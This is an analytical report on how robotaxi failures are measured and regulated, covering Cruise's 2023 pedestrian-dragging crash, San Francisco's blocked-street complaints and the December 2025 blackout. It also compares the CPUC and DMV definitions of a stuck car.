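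Cruise filed the recall at NHTSA's request but disagreed with the agency's conclusion. The company linked eight collisions, rather than ten, to the problem and maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. The recall report gives no figures for that comparison. Even if the claim is true, the braking could still be a defect if it came from a fault that causes crashes and that an update can remove.

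The investigation also covered cars that had become stuck. NHTSA found no crash or injury in the cases it reviewed, but noted that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and how visible it is.

### California's braking metric

The DMV's new rules require companies to report hard braking before anyone gets hit. According to the California State Assembly, a braking event is reportable if the car

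- loses at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 miles per hour),
- by braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds,
- in autonomous mode, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

The reporting requirement covers only cars operating under a testing permit. The company has to give the location, the speed lost and the type of object the system perceived.

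The speed threshold for reporting excludes much of the driving that robotaxis do. On a city street with a 25-mile-per-hour limit, a test car could brake repeatedly for obstacles that aren't there without triggering a report. Cars also follow each other closely on these streets, and cyclists and pedestrians are most common there. The 2023 Cruise crash happened on a street with a 25-mile-per-hour limit.

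Because the rule covers only testing, the DMV also gets no braking reports from most of Waymo's trips, even on faster roads. A company's cars might brake less in testing, when a safety driver can take over, than they do without one, and the reports would not show the difference.

Some dangerous braking falls below the reporting threshold. A car that brakes from 30 miles per hour to a stop at 4.5 metres per second squared produces no report on any road. But a driver following 10 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard would hit it with a speed difference of about 15 miles per hour.

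Unlike NHTSA's total, the reports include the type of object, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. If a company reports dozens of events for "pedestrian" on a stretch of road with no pavement, its software is probably detecting pedestrians who aren't there. But the entry records what the system perceived, so a shadow misidentified as a pedestrian may appear as a pedestrian. Companies also don't have to report whether another vehicle was close behind, which largely determines how dangerous the braking was.

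### The crash of 2 October 2023

In the Cruise crash, the car braked for a real person, and its most harmful decision came after it had stopped. The account below follows Exponent's reconstruction, which Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

At about 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The light turned green and both set off. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan.

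| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles per hour without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| +1.78 | It comes to its first stop |
| +1.83 | It starts to move again in order to pull over |
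| +5.8 | Its wheel sensors disagree, which triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The Cruise car probably could not have avoided the first impact. To miss the woman completely, it would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too. But it identifies one failure in the software, which had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the car's path but not whether they would collide with each other.

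After the impact, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The woman was lying low in front of the car, where the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software had lost reliable track of her. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side impact, which the software treated as less severe, it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane.

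The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. The car drove on with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. The software never recognised her as a person under the car. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software registered as a vehicle fault.

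According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The Cruise car's first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, too short for a remote assistant to check.

### The video and the question of blame

Cruise's staff spent the night trying to correct news reports that blamed their car for the whole crash. They had a point, since the police later found the Nissan's driver, who had fled, "most at fault". But the Cruise car itself caused the dragging, which a count of at-fault crashes could easily have omitted.

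Cruise gave journalists a video that ended just before its car hit the woman. Its head of government affairs suggested showing regulators a four-second clip at the start of their meetings to "establish clear fault of human driver", but Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone showed it. By the time of those meetings on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise told some regulators in its early communications only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

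Accounts of what the regulators saw partly conflict. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video for officials, but that a poor internet connection probably disrupted playback in three meetings. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging in those meetings, because the company had decided to rely on the video to show it. NHTSA received a copy within hours, and the city's transport agency, police and fire department saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

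The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that the firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

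The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company never got them back. Nobody would have detected the problem in time from Cruise's crash statistics because, according to the company, the crash was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

### When the safe default is wrong

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it takes the car to a minimal risk condition out of traffic, where it is less likely to cause a second crash or block the street. Cruise was wrong to let the car do so when its software had little reliable information about what the car had hit.

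The choice can be written as a comparison of expected harm. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car, D the harm from dragging that person, and B the harm from leaving the car in the lane when nobody is there. Pulling over is the better choice only if

pD < (1 − p)B.

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane, the car should pull over only if the probability of dragging someone is below about 0.1 percent. Cruise's software had detected something in front of the car, lost track of it and then registered an impact, so no reasonable estimate could have been that low. But the software acted only on the most likely point of impact. Once it classified the crash as a side impact, it pulled over, however uncertain that classification was.

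Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars in November 2023. The recall notice, quoted in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), describes the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary" after certain collisions. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed still after the collision on 2 October.

Staying still can also be unsafe. The Waymo that ran over a teenager's foot in Scottsdale stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have studied the Cruise crash and made their cars less likely to move after a collision. If so, the car stayed on the teenager's foot because of a rule that would have spared the woman in San Francisco.

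A more reliable response would be to stop and find out what is under the car before choosing between the two. That information was available in San Francisco, where the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the car's left-hand camera from the moment of impact until the car came to rest.

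## Robotaxis stopped in San Francisco traffic since 2022

Most of the driverless cars that stopped in the wrong place in San Francisco hit nobody, but they blocked a lane, a bus or a fire engine until somebody got them moving again. In late May 2022, city emergency managers began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars obstructing traffic, according to *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution*, a filing by the heads of three local agencies (Tumlin, Chang and Hillis, 2023). The next month Cruise became the first company to sell driverless rides in the city, initially only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (Fortune, 2023). In December the state allowed driverless cars to operate there at all hours.

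### How a car gets stuck

If a remote assistant's advice can't get a stopped car moving again, the company sends someone to retrieve it, and the car stays where it stopped until that person arrives. Emergency scenes are especially hard for the software because they contain hoses, flares, caution tape and officers giving hand signals. One firefighter told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the cars freeze like "a deer in the headlights".

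On 26 April 2023, a driverless Cruise car stopped just behind a fire truck on Pine Street and did not move. Firefighters stopped work to prod the car and pound on its windows until one rolled down. They then spoke by radio to a Cruise employee, who apologised for the "inconvenience" and said a team was working on moving the car. The car still did not leave right away. The firefighter who wrote the report noted that the delay could have been fatal if someone had needed that truck for a rescue.

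A Waymo failed to stop for firefighters after a garage exploded in the Sunset District on 9 February 2023. It crept towards a hose they had just filled with water, and kept going even after a police officer shouted at it and put a lit flare in front of it. The police eventually got the car into park in the middle of the intersection, where it served as a barricade. A count of blocked intersections would include this stop, even though stopping the car there protected the hose.

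Robotaxis can also block each other. Broke-Ass Stuart, a local website, describes three Waymos that deadlocked on a residential street and held up traffic in both directions. A service worker freed them by directing the one stuck mid-turn to back out.

Robotaxis sometimes block traffic simply because they are picking someone up, as human taxi drivers do. On 18 April 2023, a Waymo stopped in a lane on Castro Street to pick up a passenger. Several drivers crossed the double yellow line to get round it, and a car at the kerb could not get out.

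### The city's evidence in 2023

The state decides whether robotaxi companies can expand, so San Francisco could not stop them. To carry passengers, a company needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) as well as its DMV permit. When Waymo applied to the CPUC to charge for driverless rides across the city, local officials objected in a January 2023 letter.

The letter drew on 911 calls, social media and press reports. According to the California State Assembly's summary, cars had blocked lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. The reported incidents clustered downtown, at intersections and on streets with transit lines or bike routes. Many were on the 12 percent of streets where more than 68 percent of the city's severe and fatal injury crashes occur.

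Reports then rose sharply. Tumlin and colleagues gave the commission these monthly counts of incidents involving driverless cars:

| Month in 2023 | Cruise | Waymo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| February | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| March | 59 | 34 | 93 |
| April | 57 | 30 | 87 |

The counts include erratic driving and other problems as well as stops. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the city logged almost 600 incidents.

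The most serious evidence came from fire crews, who had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with their work by 7 August 2023, when the commission held a meeting on the subject. Some cars had blocked fire stations, forcing the department to send engines from farther away. Others had blocked the route to an emergency, entered fire scenes or come close to firefighters and their equipment. *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (Tumlin, Chang and Hillis, 2023) also says that a car that blocks a train on Muni, the city's transit service, for 15 minutes can disrupt the timetable for hours and affect tens of thousands of riders.

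These reports mostly describe delay and danger. Mission Local reviewed about 15 of the fire department's reports that spring and found that no firefighter had been run over and no fire victim had suffered because of a blocked engine. It attributed this to luck. That may be right, but the reports can't show how often a delay of a few minutes would have changed the outcome of a fire or a heart attack.

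### What the companies answered

At the August meeting, Waymo said it had retrieved stranded cars 58 times, taking ten minutes on average. These figures exclude stops that Waymo resolved remotely, so they cover only part of the city's complaint. Waymo did not explain whether it measured the time from when the car stopped or from when the company decided to send someone. The fire chief testified that some cars had interfered with her crews for 30 minutes while staff at the control centre made suggestions.

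An average of ten minutes can also include some very long stops. If 57 of the retrievals had taken six minutes each, the remaining one could have taken almost four hours.

Waymo told the meeting that it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco's police and fire departments. Cruise had also run training sessions and made videos. City officials replied that the training did not address the current problems, and that the cars needed training more than the firefighters did. According to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), an officer can move a human driver with eye contact and a gesture, but moving a robotaxi may require going through customer service, a remote adviser and a field team, and most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls.

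Both companies maintained that their cars were far safer than human drivers and had driven millions of driverless miles without a death or life-threatening injury, KQED reported, but those claims do not address complaints about blocked streets.

Waymo also argued that unplanned stops should not be considered in a permit application, and that cities could deal with disruption through ordinary traffic enforcement. The second argument was weak at the time because officers could give a driverless car a parking ticket, but state law gave them no way to cite it for a moving violation such as failing to yield to a fire engine. A human driver faced a $490 fine and a point on their licence for the same violation.

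### The approvals of August 2023 and the cut that followed

On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at all hours and with no limit on fleet size. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the decision on Waymo, accepts that stops in unsafe places endanger passengers and other road users. But the commission had no standard for operational performance in its rules, and it concluded that the city's "anecdotes" were not "a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change the outcome.

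The commission's point about the evidence was reasonable. The city had also estimated Waymo's injury rate at 1.3 times the national average, but from only two injury crashes in 1.92 million miles. A fleet with exactly the average rate would have two or more injury crashes over that distance about 45 percent of the time.

However, the commission's position on the stops was circular. Tumlin and Chang (2023) pointed out in *Joint Post Workshop Comments* that no California regulator required companies to report unplanned stops. The city could therefore report only those that passers-by and its own staff happened to notice. The commission promised to collect better data later. It could instead have approved a limited service and made further growth depend on that data, roughly as the city had asked. One commissioner, Genevieve Shiroma, wanted to delay the vote to find out why the incidents were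 happening.

Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet. Halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of blocked streets, but it doesn't change how often each car blocks one. Cruise's driverless service ended after the crash that October.

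Waymo's cars also kept getting stuck. Mission Local (2023) described a 30-second video from Valencia Street that August in which five drivers steered into the bike lane to pass a stalled Waymo.

### From 2024 to 2026

In 2024, California's legislature responded to the city's complaints by passing AB 1777. The law requires companies to maintain a dedicated emergency phone line and to equip certain cars with a two-way voice link for first responders. It also lets emergency officials move a car themselves, have it moved, or send companies messages about areas to avoid.

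San Francisco's Traffic Management Center, the transit agency's control room, now logs "Driverless Car Incidents" as a separate category. Fast Company magazine obtained the centre's data. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* that the centre's calls to Waymo to resolve incidents have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024 and show no sign of getting shorter.

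This number measures how long the calls take, not how long a street stays blocked. A blockage starts before anyone calls and may end during the call or well after it. The number also covers only incidents that led to a call, which are probably worse than average. It is better evidence of how much city staff time the stops take up, since each call occupies a staff member for 20 minutes. Waymo has said it is developing ways to work more smoothly with transit staff.

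A CNN review of police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos also documented hundreds of Waymo incidents, including interference with emergency responders, but gave no incident rate (summarised in SFist, June 2026).

The largest jam since the blackout of December 2025 followed the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people tried to leave the waterfront. Some Waymos ran out of battery in the road. Near the Presidio, one disabled car stopped at Lake and Arguello Streets, and other robotaxis lined up behind it instead of driving round it. A resident told the San Francisco Chronicle that human drivers were slow to realise the queue wasn't moving, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that Waymo staff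 and local authorities, particularly the fire department, needed several hours to clear the cars.

Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* cites a New York Times report that the robotaxis left some people stuck behind them for over three hours. Waymo didn't cause all of that delay, since leaving the fireworks would have been slow anyway. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports Waymo's statement that unplanned road closures had added to the congestion. Nobody has estimated how much of the delay the robotaxis caused.

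Cities still cannot approve, refuse or tailor robotaxi service. In November 2026, San Diego officials were asking state lawmakers for more local control after a Waymo backed through trolley crossing gates, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

### What the complaints can and cannot show

San Francisco's incident counts, like the federal crash counts, don't come with mileage figures. Most of the incidents reported in early 2023 involved Cruise, but the city could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove fewer miles. Each company's count more than tripled between February and March. It is unlikely that both fleets tripled in size in a month or that both companies' software got worse at once. A shared cause is more plausible, such as that month's storms or more diligent reporting by city staff.

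The denominator for stoppage rates is still incomplete. Waymo publishes its mileage but not how many of its cars are on San Francisco's streets at a given moment, an omission that *How many Waymos is too many Waymos?* (2026) criticized.

Even rough mileage figures make parking ticket counts more informative. Waymo received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) links the rise to the growth of the fleet, which explains only part of it. Waymo reports that its driverless cars covered 13.5 million miles in San Francisco in 2024. It puts its Bay Area total at 53.5 million miles through the end of 2025 and 82.4 million through June 2026, an increase of 28.9 million in half a year. Monthly mileage was therefore about 4 times as high in 2026 as in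 2024, while the monthly number of tickets was about 13 times as high. The comparison is rough because the 2026 mileage covers the whole Bay Area, but on these figures tickets per million miles about tripled, from 44 to 132.

The parking tickets don't show whether Waymo's cars started parking worse or officers started ticketing them more often, and a badly parked car doesn't necessarily block a lane. Tickets for obstructing traffic are more relevant. *Waymo's Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that Waymo received 124 of them in 2024. Comparing that figure with tickets for human drivers would still be risky, because a human who sees an officer coming can drive off.

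The number of complaints also depends on how many people see the stops. According to the January 2023 letter, most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. Suppose a fleet has 100 bad stops a month, and people report 1 in 20 at night and 1 in 4 during the day. Moving all service from night to day would raise the number of reports to the city from 5 to 25 a month, even though the cars stop no more often. Companies extended their hours in this period, so some of the increase in complaints probably came from having more witnesses.

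The map of incidents has the same problem. Many of the stops cluster downtown, where a blocked lane disrupts traffic the most. Downtown streets also have more people to report a stop, and probably more robotaxis, so the clusters don't show that a car is more likely to get stuck there.

In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Those stops should count when measuring how much robotaxis disrupt the city, but not when measuring how well the software drives.

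The largest gap is the lack of a figure for how often human drivers block traffic, though they double-park and their cars break down every day. When a robotaxi replaces a ride-hail car that would have double-parked, the fair measure is the difference between the blockages the two cause. Counting every robotaxi blockage as an additional one would be right only if robotaxis replaced no human driving.

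Philip Koopman told Fast Company that robotaxis impose burdens on other road users "that are not there with human drivers". This is true of some stops, such as the one on Pine Street, because most human drivers would have moved when a firefighter told them to. It is less true of the pick-up on Castro Street.

### A fair rate for blocked streets

A fair comparison would measure the blockage itself, whatever caused it. For each type of road, the rate would be

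R = 1,000 × Σ(lᵢ × tᵢ) / H,

where lᵢ is the number of lanes that stop i blocks, tᵢ is how long it blocks them in minutes, and H is the number of hours the fleet spends in traffic on that type of road. R is the number of blocked lane-minutes per thousand vehicle-hours. A car that blocks one lane for 12 minutes adds 12 lane-minutes, and a car that stops diagonally across two lanes for the same time adds 24.

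The roads have to be separated because an overall rate can hide the worst results. In this invented example, a robotaxi fleet spends a third of its time on streets with transit lines:

| Road type | Robotaxi hours | Lane-minutes blocked by robotaxis | Robotaxi rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets with transit | 45,000 | 540 | 12 | 6 |
| Other streets | 90,000 | 180 | 2 | 9 |
| All, at the robotaxis' mix of roads | 135,000 | 720 | 5.3 | 8 |

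The robotaxis block traffic a third less than human drivers overall, but twice as much on streets where each blockage can delay a full bus.

The definition of a blockage has to work for both robotaxis and human drivers. In June 2023, Tumlin and Chang proposed that companies report any unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that required remote or in-person help. That would be useful for finding software faults, but it can't be applied to human drivers, since a double-parked driver needs no help to leave. It would also miss planned stops. Cruise reported no pick-ups or drop-offs more than 18 inches from the kerb in the quarter ending in February 2023, while the city was receiving reports that its cars normally stopped in a travel lane. A rule that covers both groups would count any vehicle that stands in a travel lane for 30 seconds when traffic and signals would let it move.

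Companies could supply the robotaxi data from their own logs. The data on human drivers would require a survey, for example with cameras that record every blockage and the traffic on a sample of streets of each type. The cameras would also record robotaxis, so the footage could be used to check the companies' reports. H should exclude hours spent in a legal parking space, because otherwise a company could lower its rate by leaving idle cars at the kerb.

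Anyone reporting the rate would also need to give the distribution of stop durations. A thousand half-minute pick-ups block a lane for the same total time as one breakdown of just over eight hours, but only the breakdown can keep a tram line shut all day.

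## The December 2025 blackout and two ways of counting stuck cars

California has two official definitions of a stuck robotaxi that give very different totals for the same day. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars standing at dark traffic lights. The cars had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more under the definition the state's utilities commission adopted in 2024, but would have had at most 63 under the one the DMV adopted in 2026.

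### How the cars got stuck

A fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, cut power to nearly a third of the city. In answers to questions from a judge at the commission, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly. Some lights had failed by noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.

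Waymo started calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

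By this account, the software usually recognised the dark lights correctly. Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution for any one car, but hundreds of cars in the area relied on the same staff. A team that can handle scattered problems can be too small when one event causes the same problem everywhere.

### Why the waits kept growing

Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many its staff could answer, but a small example shows what happens when the first number exceeds the second. Suppose remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute. With λ requests arriving and μ answers going out per minute, a car that asks t minutes after the surge began has to wait

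W = (λ − μ)t / μ.

In the example, the wait is 2 minutes after 8 minutes, 7.5 minutes after half an hour and 15 minutes after an hour.

The commission requires a company to report a stop individually once it reaches two minutes. For the first eight minutes of the surge, none of these waits is that long. After that, every new request leads to a reportable stop, even though requests are arriving no faster than before.

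The backlog also outlasts the surge. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting. If requests then fall back to 15 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only five a minute and takes another hour to clear. This may be one reason the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Cars heading to the depot also had to cross dark intersections.

In a real fleet, the growth levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. Let N be the number of cars and s the average number of minutes a car drives before it needs confirmation. The number of waiting cars, Q, stops growing when the cars that are still moving ask exactly as often as staff answer:

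(N − Q) / s = μ, so Q = N − μs.

If 800 cars each send a request every 32 minutes, 25 requests a minute arrive at first, as in the example above. The queue settles at 800 − 20 × 32 = 160 cars, and each waits eight minutes. If more lights fail and each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes, the queue settles at 400 cars, or half the fleet, and each waits 20 minutes. The number of stuck cars more than doubles, although each moving car sends requests only 60 percent more often.

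A company can shorten such a queue by taking cars off the road, adding staff or reducing how often the cars request help. Waymo took cars off the road that evening and later changed its software to reduce these requests. Outsiders can't check whether it has enough staff. At a March 2026 hearing before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

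The formula doesn't account for one car delaying another, which makes things worse. A car waiting at an intersection can hold up the robotaxi behind it, which may then stop long enough to need help too.

### What the city recorded

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency management departments. It identified 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car.

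Even the higher figure covers only a small share of the stops. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more about 38 times for every incident the city recorded, though the two counts cover slightly different periods. Many of those stops may not have disrupted anyone. But SFMTA says its staff put their emergency duties ahead of paperwork, and that controllers mentioned more blocked transit vehicles than they wrote down. In seven of the recorded incidents, Waymos blocked Muni vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

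The fire department's dispatch records contain three cases:

- Firefighters reached the burning PG&E substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for the units behind them.
- Dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma and 7th Streets at 5:14 p.m. A disabled Waymo stopped it on the way, and it arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire unit was trying to reach a burning building nearby. The city had told robotaxi companies to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m. At 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

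The records do not show what happened to the person waiting for the ambulance, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm the 40 minutes did. The first case happened well before requests surged at 5 p.m., so the queue cannot explain every case. Waymo may still be right that its cars coped with dark traffic lights early on, because a fire scene is a different problem for the software.

Callers to Waymo's emergency phone line also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone. SFMTA says most of that time was on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. Dispatchers had similar trouble during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the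 mayor sent a text message.

On the day of these delays, the 911 centre received 3,978 calls, against a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58 percent. Most of the 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis. The power cut caused both the stuck cars and the extra emergencies, so a stop that evening was more likely to delay an ambulance than a stop of the same length on an ordinary Saturday.

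Waymo and the city disagree about how often first responders had to move a car. Waymo knew of two cases between noon and 11 p.m., while the city documented at least four between 2 p.m. and midnight. The city's count ran an hour later, which might account for part of the difference, but neither has published a list that would settle it.

### Stops, cars and retrievals

Some accounts of the blackout give the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area over the whole period. There were 1,593 stops, an average of almost two per car, though some cars probably had several and others none.

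The total also includes stops away from dark intersections. Waymo says it may include cars held up by erratic drivers, heavy traffic from the blackout, or routine conditions such as a congested merge, and that the number therefore does not indicate how much its cars affected traffic.

This caveat is reasonable, but Waymo doesn't estimate how many stops it applies to. Experts could estimate the share of ordinary stops to within about 10 percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 100 of the 1,593. SFMTA has proposed that city staff and the companies review the data together.

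More than 96 percent of the stops, or at least 1,530, ended when the car drove on by itself. At most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. SFMTA wrote "as many as 64" because it used a rounded 4 percent. SFCTA wrote "at least 63" without giving a source. If both limits of 63 are right, the number was exactly 63. Waymo says some of those cars were parked out of the flow of traffic, so fewer than 63 had to be removed from a traffic lane.

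The 96 percent figure describes how the stops ended, not how long they lasted. A car that waited three minutes for an answer and one that waited 40 minutes both count as having driven on. The judge had asked for the durations, but Waymo's reply doesn't include them, and the company also declined to give them at the March hearing.

Only a minimum can be calculated for the total stopped time, which is 53 hours if each of the 1,593 stops lasted two minutes. If the average was ten minutes, the total was about 266 hours. The minimum is less than 1 percent of the time that 829 cars could have spent in the area over 11 hours, but the true share could be several times higher.

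### What each agency counts

The California Public Utilities Commission counts a stuck car as a stoppage event if the car is operating under the commission's permit, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays stopped for a set time. Outside assistance includes advice from a remote assistant. Companies must describe each stop of two minutes or more individually and report monthly totals and averages for stops of 30 seconds or more.

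The California DMV defines a vehicle immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane after which a driverless car cannot continue driving itself, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. The DMV added this measure in April 2026, when it dropped disengagement reports.

| | Stoppage event (utilities commission, 2024) | Vehicle immobilization (DMV, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
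| Place | Anywhere the car stops while under the commission's permit | An active travel lane on a public road |
| Help needed | Any outside assistance, including remote advice | Retrieval, or a human driving the car |
| Minimum duration | 30 seconds for fleet totals, two minutes for individual reports | None |
| Total for 20 December 2025 | 1,593 of two minutes or more | At most 63 |

The second total is hypothetical, since the DMV's rule did not yet exist. It includes at most 4 percent of the events because nearly every car eventually moved on without a human driver.

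The DMV's definition is easier to apply, because a company knows when it has sent someone to fetch a car. It is harder to know whether a car needed the remote advice it received. Waymo raised this objection before the commission adopted its definition and again after the blackout, saying that nobody can be certain remote assistance was necessary without an expert review of each event.

However, whether a car needs to be retrieved is a poor guide to how much its stop disrupts a street. Suppose one car blocks a lane for 40 minutes until a remote assistant answers, and then drives off. Another stops for one minute before a firefighter gets in and moves it. The DMV would count only the second. The commission's rules cover both, and they include the one-minute stop because the commission's fleet totals count stops of any length that need help in person.

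If only retrievals are counted, a company could lower its count by leaving a street blocked for longer. A company that sends a driver after five minutes has an immobilization to report, but it has none if it lets the car wait another 20 minutes for remote advice and the car then drives on. There is no evidence that Waymo did this on 20 December, but a falling number of immobilizations would not prove that streets were clearing faster.

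California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* makes the definition less clear. It lists a command from a remote assistant as one way the car might have been removed, but by the regulation's definition, a car that needs only such a command is not immobilized. A company that followed the template's list might report many more stops than one that followed the regulation. The template's time field supports the narrower reading, since it is for how long the car stood before a human drove it.

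The California State Assembly's paper on the new rules has a similar problem. It gives the blackout as an example of immobilization, but adds that the cars "ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot". A car that completed its trip without a human driver would not count as immobilized. According to the same paper, the DMV had previously learned of immobilizations only from social media and the news.

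The commission's broader definition can overstate how long a car was stuck because it counts from when the car first stops, even if that stop was routine. If a car waits 100 seconds at a red light and then needs 25 seconds of help, the company reports a stop of 125 seconds. In the heavy traffic of 20 December, a few seconds of remote advice could have made a long wait behind other vehicles reportable. This supports Waymo's caveat, though nobody knows how often it happened.

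Reporting under the order could also miss some stops. The order requires individual reports for events "in passenger service", which the commission describes elsewhere in the same decision as waiting for a booking, driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger. A car returning to the depot after 5:55 p.m. was arguably doing none of these. But another passage requires companies to report any stop while operating under the commission's permit. If a company relied on the narrower wording, its quarterly report could leave out stops from the hours when the city received the most complaints.

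### Whether a cautious stop is a problem

In May 2023 the commission's staff had first proposed that companies report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition, the fallback state for when it cannot continue a trip. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox objected that the DMV requires cars to be able to reach this state, and that many such stops indicate no safety or operational problem. They wanted to report only the cars that their staff had to retrieve from the street, which is close to what the DMV later adopted. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association argued that data on minimal risk conditions had no bearing on safety.

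San Francisco took the opposite view. It suggested that reports of every call for remote assistance could be helpful, even if not every call indicated a problem.

The companies are right that stopping may be the safest thing a car can do when its sensors fail, and a regulator that penalised each stop would encourage companies to keep faulty cars moving. But the number of stops still matters. Each stop to wait for confirmation on 20 December may have been defensible, yet together the stopped cars blocked buses and an ambulance. Someone has to count cautious stops to notice if they are becoming more frequent, more clustered or longer.

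The blackout also exposed a weakness in the staff's proposal. A car that pauses at a dark traffic light to request advice has not necessarily abandoned its trip, so a company could argue that it never entered a minimal risk condition. Reports based on that condition might have left out many of that evening's stops. The commission's final definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether the car was stationary and needed help, not on the state of its software.

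### What the public can see

The commission now collects much of the information needed to judge these stops. For each stop of two minutes or more, the company must report the start and end times, the location, how the stop ended, and whether the car blocked a travel lane, a bike lane, a transit vehicle or first responders. If staff had to come in person, the company must also report when it sent them and when they arrived.

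Little of this is available to anyone else. When the commission adopted the rules, it postponed deciding which data companies could keep confidential. At a conference with the judge on 9 January 2026, Waymo claimed confidentiality for its stoppage data. Three weeks later it voluntarily released its blackout totals, but said it still claimed confidentiality for the fleet-level data in its quarterly reports. In February SFMTA wrote that the city had no access to the details it needed, including how long the stops lasted and how close they were to fire stations and transit lines.

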